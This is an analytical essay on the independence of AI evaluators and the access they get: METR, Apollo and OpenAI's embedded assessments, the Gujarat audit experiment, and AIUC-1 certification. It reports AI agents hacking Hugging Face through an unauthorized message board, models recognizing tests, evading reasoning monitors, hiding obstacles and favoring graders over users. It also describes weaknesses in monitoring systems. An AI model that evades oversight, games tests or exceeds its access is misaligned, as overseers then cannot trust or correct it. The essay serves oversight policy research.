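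Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

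Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had sent them. So the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Water pollution clearly fell, while the smaller drop in air pollution could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also inflate this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

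Auditors had reputations under the old system too, but the plants hired them, so a reputation for leniency brought them business. The defenders' argument works only if whoever picks the tester wants a strict one. A frontier lab might want one if its customers refused to believe any other kind. But the hospital group can't tell a strict tester from a lenient one, so it puts little pressure on the lab to hire a strict one.

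### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues changed who pays the auditor, but they also nearly doubled the fee, took away the plant's power to dismiss its auditor and added back-checks. Because they introduced these changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks achieve little if plants can still rehire the most lenient auditor. A higher fee won't stop a plant from bribing an auditor whose readings nobody repeats, and random assignment of auditors is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

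Two comparisons offer clues about the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately if a college had recently back-checked one of their plants. The researchers did not randomize either comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

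*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines payment more directly, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had inspected the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. The auditors were not assigned at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those whose buyers pay.

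Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

These three cases are good evidence that reputation alone is not enough to keep an assessor honest. They are weaker evidence of how much bias to expect in AI, where many testers are nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about the technology.

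### What AI testers receive from the labs

Certification is the closest match to the old system in Gujarat, because a software firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system picks and pays the certifier.

Frontier model testers have more varied funding. Brundage and colleagues report that organizations that assess AI, such as Apollo Research, generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier labs. METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

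METR now also refuses donations from frontier labs' employees. An older post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, described METR as open to such donations within limits and "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

However, METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which labs sell use of their models. It used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis during an eleven-week study of the company in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gives METR's staff equipment and a place to work in its offices. The tokens matter because METR would struggle to test a model without them, even though it can't use them to pay salaries.

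Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic, when announcing the deal, acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client's fee, so the bigger concern may be its other business with Anthropic. A pseudonymous commentator, claudenews (2026), in *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, describes Accenture as a customer for Anthropic's coding tool and a partner that helps other companies adopt Claude. A damning evaluation could make it harder for Accenture to persuade those companies.

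A tester can also have ties to a competitor of the company it evaluates. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds but would not forbid the arrangement. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake did bias Goodfire, it would probably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI.

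Labs also control access to their models, which testers need more than money. Brundage and colleagues warn that a tester may soften its findings to keep its access to future models. There are signs of this even at METR, which had refused the labs' money but still needed their permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, though it stands by its conclusions. Such comparisons are among the most useful things an outside tester can offer a buyer. A reader's comment on the report describes a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could quietly drop out, and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

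### METR's ties to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedding evaluators such as METR in every frontier lab, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, attacked the comparison within days. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not.

Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

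Besides the free tokens, METR received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that program. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

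Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) broadens the argument about money, noting that wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Without accusing anyone of bad faith, Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Few people would trust an oil-company safety inspector with this many ties to the oil industry.

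AI companies and safety officials defended METR to Curi, saying that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. METR examined an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and one of the lead investigators is married to a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that the researcher joined the board after the investigation had ended.

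A better reply is METR's record of criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, a METR review (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

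That record is reasonable evidence that METR publishes conclusions Anthropic would not welcome, but it doesn't rule out that METR softened or dropped other findings. It also doesn't weaken Gyges's point about authority, since Anthropic was free to respond differently.

### Pooled funds, insurers and random assignment

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the assessed company pay, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. They recommend none of them because there is so little evidence on how well each works.

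The Gujarat experiment supports a pooled fund, which was one part of a successful package. A fund would also be cheap. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split that $15 million equally, each would pay about $2.5 million. Governing the fund is the difficult part, because if the labs decided which testers received grants, they would still be choosing their own assessors.

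More money could also ease the shortage of testers. elizabethbarnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its hiring because labs were offering such high salaries. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized frontier AI evaluation had a few hundred full-time employees in total, including those at government institutes. Apollo had between 15 and 20.

Insurers are well suited to pay the assessor because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They funded the early American electrical laboratory that became UL. The credit-rating research also offers some indirect support, since the investors who paid one of the agencies also bore the losses. An insurer that covers wrong payments by invoice agents would have good reason to hire a strict tester, and would soon have claims data to judge the tester by. It would have much less reason to investigate a disaster that its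 policy excludes or whose claims would exceed the policy's limit.

Random assignment also worked as part of the Gujarat package, but the researchers had between 34 and 42 audit firms to choose from each year. Frontier testing has only a handful of specialized nonprofits. Apollo specializes in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so a random draw could easily send the wrong one. A regulator could instead assign a tester competent in the relevant field, even if there were only two. The lab then couldn't dismiss a tester for an unwelcome report, which is probably more important than the randomness.

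### Rotation and back-checks

Rotation would force a lab to change its assessor every few years. Short, Toffel and Hugill's finding about repeat visits supports rotating individual assessors, but there is less support for rotating whole organizations. Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favor of compulsory rotation of financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

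If assessors in frontier AI were rotated, a new team might need months to understand a lab's systems, and inexperienced teams tend to find fewer problems. Replacing some members each year would keep most of the team's knowledge while preventing long personal relationships with the lab's staff.

Back-checks have better evidence behind them, and AI makes them easier in one respect. A lab can save an exact copy of a model, so a second tester can repeat the first one's work on the same version, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. At Gujarat's rate of 20 percent, back-checking the work of ten testers would take about two more testers. In Gujarat, colleges that could not compete for the audits did the back-checks, and government institutes such as CAISI could do them for AI. Back-checking would cost the institutes far less than doing every assessment themselves.

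A back-check can expose a tester who invented a result or ran a test badly, but not a model that recognizes both tests.

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Disclosure takes almost no effort and disqualifies no testers. Gyges could quote METR on its social ties only because METR had written about them. But disclosure helps only if readers know how to use the information. A hospital manager who learns that an evaluator used to share an office with lab employees has no way to work out how much less to trust the report.

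Current disclosure rules also have gaps. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this but could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question. The journal PNAS requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Adding a similar period and a question about pending job offers to AEF-1 would be an easy improvement.

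Cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, go further by making people wait before moving between a lab and a tester. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the factory study tested them, so the case for them rests mostly on the common-sense concern that testers may be lenient with a company where they hope to work or still have friends.

They would also shrink the pool of testers when testers are already scarce. A four-year wait imposed in December 2026 would exclude anyone who had worked at a frontier lab since December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. That includes most of the people who know how labs train current models. A narrower rule could bar people from assessing a recent employer and from negotiating a job with a company while they assess it. American heart associations use a helpful compromise on the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with a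 relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former lab engineer could explain a training log to the other assessors without signing the conclusion.

### Liability for negligent assessors

If patients or suppliers could sue a careless tester, the tester would have a financial reason to be thorough whoever paid its fee, but there is only modest evidence that this works in practice. In the PIP breast implant case, the French courts took about a decade to settle that the certifier had been negligent. Gujarat's regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but that threat did little to prevent false reports before the back-checks began, presumably because auditors seldom expected to be caught.

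Liability could also make the shortage worse. An organization with 35 employees could not pay for even a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, and insurance against one might be unavailable or cost more than the testing. Large consultancies could bear the risk more easily, but they are the testers most likely to have other business with the labs.

For now, a limited form of liability seems more workable. A tester would be liable for inventing results, concealing a conflict of interest or claiming to have run tests that it skipped, but not for missing a misaligned model after a careful search. Brundage and colleagues make a compatible proposal to give auditors legal protection only if they follow established best practices. Courts could then judge a tester's conduct from its files and the back-checks, without first deciding whether the model was aligned.

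## Can an outsider see enough to judge a model's alignment?

An assessor with no ties to a lab can still reach the wrong conclusion if the lab shows it too little. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could measure emissions by putting a probe in the chimney, but no instrument measures a model's aims. An assessor has to infer them from how the model behaves, how it reasons and how the lab trained it, and the lab decides how much of this evidence the assessor sees.

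### Five kinds of access

Suppose an outside tester wants to know whether a new model would ever invent purchase orders and hide the fact.

A tester with only the public interface can do what any customer can, for example build an invoice agent on the model, disconnect the database and count the orders the agent makes up. One made-up order disproves the claim that the model never makes up orders, but a thousand runs without one are much weaker evidence for the claim, because the model may have recognized the test or a filter may have blocked the bad answers.

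Some labs also share checkpoints from training. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported giving testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Comparing checkpoints can reveal how a tendency develops. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn higher scores from a grader. They found that models can come to favor what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as this training continues. An invoice agent with this tendency could put pleasing its reviewers ahead of paying the right people.

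A tester who can read a model's chain of thought can often tell whether the model misread a database error or decided to cover one up. For METR's study of several companies in early 2026, each company shared its most capable internal model and that model's raw reasoning. Some testers can also examine the signals that pass through a model's network as it works. With either method, a damning result is much stronger evidence than a clean one, because a model may leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal signals.

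Labs publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests, as Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). A tester with the training records, which include the data, the scoring rules and the lab's attempts to fix bad behavior, could check whether the training tasks resembled the tests. The records are also the best evidence on whether training directly rewarded deception, although a scoring rule that looks harmless may still teach unwanted behavior.

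An embedded assessor works inside the company and may be able to question engineers, read incident reports and search the logs of the lab's own use of the model, which cover ordinary work rather than staged tests. But the logs are only as reliable as the lab's monitoring, and METR has found weaknesses in such monitoring at two labs. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found more in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

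| Access | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model misbehaves in a particular situation | Whether good behavior continues outside tests |
| Early checkpoints | A bad tendency grew or shrank during training | What caused the change |
| Reasoning and internals | The model misbehaved deliberately or by mistake | Aims that leave no readable trace |
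| Training records | Training did not directly reward the behavior | What the model learned from harmless-looking rewards |
| Embedded work | Monitors saw no attempts during the lab's own use | Attempts that the monitors missed |

The ranking is rough because "embedded" describes where assessors work more than what they can see. An assessor who works at the lab but can read only six documents knows less than an outsider with the full training records.

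### Why evaluation awareness affects everyone's tests

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, introduced in November 2026, illustrate the problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But the system card recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

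The better workplace score could therefore mean that the model behaves better, or that it is better at recognizing a simulated workplace. Awareness of being tested did not hide every fault, though. In two other tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This would matter to a hospital group whose purchase-order database sometimes goes down.

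If a model can tell when it is being tested, a tester's figures can understate its misbehavior. Suppose it recognizes a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in the rest at the same rate *m* as in deployment. The tester then sees misbehavior at a rate of only *m*(1 − *r*). After *n* trials without misbehavior, the 3/*n* rule limits this lower rate, so the true rate *m* could be as high as 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)).

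If the model recognizes none of the tests, 3,000 clean trials rule out an error rate above about 0.1 percent. If it recognizes 90 percent of them, the same trials rule out only rates above 1 percent, and if it recognizes them all, the trials rule out nothing. The tester also doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognizes. The tester can count how often the model writes that it seems to be in a test, but the model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

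This weakens the provider's tests as much as the outsider's, since both depend on staged situations. The provider may even make the problem worse, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes their tests may teach it what those tests look like. An outsider who runs its own new tests then has an advantage, but one who only reviews the provider's results does not.

Testers can partly reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. They can build tests from records of real work, so that the tests contain fewer clues. If they have access to the model's internals, they can try to suppress the signals associated with being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. They can also study what the model did in ordinary use. All three methods work best with material that only the lab or its customers have, which is the strongest argument for giving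 assessors inside access.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

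Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives these terms only to METR. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. A reader who sees that an outside body has evaluated an Anthropic model therefore needs to check which terms applied.

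OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
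- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models' internals to help monitor and correct training runs.

The first three projects could test a claim OpenAI makes about its models. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work may improve the models without giving the public much reason to trust them.

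OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. It had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, in principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that a model already on sale deceives its users, because customers could protect themselves if they knew.

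Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, do not let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under the same agreement, assessors contacted by employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

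Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The staff can also read raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

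Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is probably the most damaging restriction, because one of the main reasons for embedding assessors was that a misaligned model could do harm inside a lab before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full findings.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its pilot does not offer this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems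 right, though the agreements still give outsiders much more access than a few weeks with a finished model would.

### A review of one document

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much these terms matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before announcing its new policy on evaluators, and it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

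A review of this kind can expose bad reasoning. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a survey as evidence that its model could not automate research. The sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

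A reviewer who has only the company's document cannot discover what the company left out. If the company never mentions that a model falsified records during training, the reviewer can at most ask whether anyone looked. Even if Anthropic never used its veto, readers cannot tell whether a reviewer found nothing worse or toned down a criticism to get the review published. Jurkovic and colleagues reduced that doubt by disclosing the terms but could not remove it.

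### An estimate without most of its evidence

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which was about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This question concerns capability more than alignment, but it matters for alignment because if models improve twice as fast, the lab has about half as long to study each level of capability before the next one arrives.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending in late October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

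METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' capabilities. Since October 2025, scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the wide range of estimates makes that figure more a judgment than a measurement. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

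The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure but hid how close the speedup was to two, which an outsider could discover only by reading the private report.

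However, the public cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed the redactions at information that could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it said much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Other experts, who could not see that evidence, might therefore have read it differently.

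Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods that accelerate AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic also benefits from secrecy, and it decided what to remove. The right it used to remove material was broader than the narrow categories it had announced for the METR team in October, so later reports should show whether the new terms make a difference. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

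On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement fits METR's view that the August report had understated the acceleration. It does not show whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, or whether METR's work influenced the decision.

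### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unauthorized message board. An incident like this is valuable evidence about alignment because no evaluator had asked for or staged the behavior. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior, because it arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee investigate at its offices for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their account. The investigators tried to form their own understanding of how the agents had behaved, focusing mostly on July 7 to July 13. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

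Redaction was therefore a smaller problem here than in the Anthropic assessment, but time was a much bigger one. Three people working for six days had at most 18 person-days, while the team at Anthropic had more than 130. Eighteen person-days may be enough to reconstruct what some agents did in one week, but it is very little time to search for similar behavior in other months, trace it to a stage of training and test whether OpenAI's repairs worked. OpenAI also controlled the building, the records and the length of the visit, and it had an interest in how the public understood the incident.

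Longer investigations are expensive. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years of work. Assuming an experienced researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads, which may be low given what labs pay, the staff would cost $1 million before any spending on computing. An AAL-2 audit starts at about that price.

Staffing is probably a tighter constraint than money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it has only about 35 employees. Sending a team of six to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, leaving nobody to develop new tests or run the office.

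### Access without agreed methods

An assessor with access to a model can look for evidence but may not find any or know what it means. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Cotra thinks people talk about auditing and verification as if the science were more advanced than it is. She argues that companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

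Cotra's argument is a persuasive reason not to treat an assessor's access to a model as proof that the model is aligned. Even if METR had unlimited access and found no sign of deception, readers would still have to ask whether its methods could have detected any. But the argument is a weak reason to delay access, because researchers need training records and real incidents to develop better methods.

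Outsiders' access has been most useful for finding faults in labs' claims. They have found a miscounted survey answer, gaps in monitoring at two labs, and a public statement that was more reassuring than the private estimate behind it. Fixing such faults makes a lab easier to trust. An outsider can therefore see enough to reject a poor case for a model's alignment, and with deep access can reject most of them. But nobody, inside or outside the lab, can yet see enough to certify that a highly capable model is aligned.

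### Inspecting a model without exposing its secrets

A sealed computer can resolve some of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. The lab loads its model, the tester loads a set of private tests, and the machine releases only the results that both sides agreed on beforehand. The lab never sees the tests, so it cannot train its next model on them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this kind of environment on small systems.

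A lab could also publish a hash of its training logs each day. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but an assessor who later reads the logs can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them since. This check would have little value if the lab had left something out of the logs from the start.

A lab can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular model produced the answers in a test. The lab first publishes a hash of the model's weights. For each answer the model gives, the lab also computes a mathematical proof that the model with those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Computing a proof takes far more work than running the model, so the method is impractical for long tests of a frontier model.

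These techniques can establish that a tester examined the right model and that nobody changed the records, but not that the test measures alignment. Running the test on a sealed computer also does not prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested.

They also do little for evidence that requires judgment, such as the material Anthropic redacted. A second team, chosen by someone other than the lab, would be a simpler and more useful check there. It could read the same evidence under the same duty of confidentiality and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but the public would no longer depend on one team's reading of the evidence.

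## Is there a standard that alignment can be certified against?

The hospital group can already buy something close to a certified invoice agent. The accounting software company BlackLine announced in November 2026 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). People who work on AI safety and security disagree about what such a certificate is worth.

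Some want to start certifying agents now and improve the certificates through use. Companies are already buying agents, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, argues that organizations without a standard improvise, usually poorly. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser is more cautious. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he expects a new certification to earn credibility only over several cycles, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask harder questions.

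Others think that a certificate without a valid test behind it will mislead buyers, who may check an agent less because it is certified. Certification improves with experience only if somebody notices when a certificate was wrong. Thieves soon expose a badly designed lock, but an agent that invents convincing purchase orders could go unnoticed and keep its certificate for years.

### Claims and measures that do not exist yet

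Cotra argued in September 2026 that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature. When an accountant checks a company's cash balance, the company has stated a figure, the bank can confirm it, and the profession has rules about how large an error must be to matter. Nothing comparable exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. According to Cotra, no company has even published claims that cover all the important questions.

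Cotra therefore proposes that outside investigators spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence. Like scientists, they would form hypotheses about how a model might misbehave, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Rival labs could then copy each other's safety methods, which, for legal and social reasons, they seldom share privately. Scientists with no stake in a lab's success could join the discussion about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident partly followed this approach. It included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

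This is a strong argument against certifying a frontier model as safe from loss of control. It is much weaker against certifying a narrow claim about an agent, such as "this agent releases no payment without a matching purchase order", which is precise and fairly easy to check. Cotra does expect the industry to eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. Cotra's disagreement with people who want certificates now is partly about which work should come first.

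### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the software firm's management practices, so the firm could hold one and still sell an agent that invents purchase orders. The standard's main advantage is that outside bodies check the certifiers. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025.

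AIUC-1 comes closer to what the hospital group wants because it includes testing the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded startup, launched the standard in 2025. The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, describes the later stages of the process. AIUC's staff help the applicant fill gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. They then test the agent with hostile scenarios to see whether it makes up answers, leaks data, uses tools unsafely or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The British standards body BSI also offers this audit. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part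 as assessing the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the tests recur at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer service agents and holds the certificate. Since the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

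The number of tests seems to vary. *AIUC-1*, a page on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev, quotes the automation company UiPath as citing "more than 2,000" scenarios in its certification. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester chose the scenarios and how many failures the standard allows.

Some of these tests are relevant to alignment, since an agent that invents a purchase order has made up an answer and may have misused a tool. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. AIUC-1 also does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which product to submit and with which tools and data. A software firm could submit its invoice agent with payments switched off, and the hospital group would learn this only by reading the scope of the audit.

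AIUC raises the same concerns as other assessors that have several interests in the result. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. The vendor picks the auditor. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. But like any insurer, AIUC has no such incentive to prevent harm that never leads to a claim.

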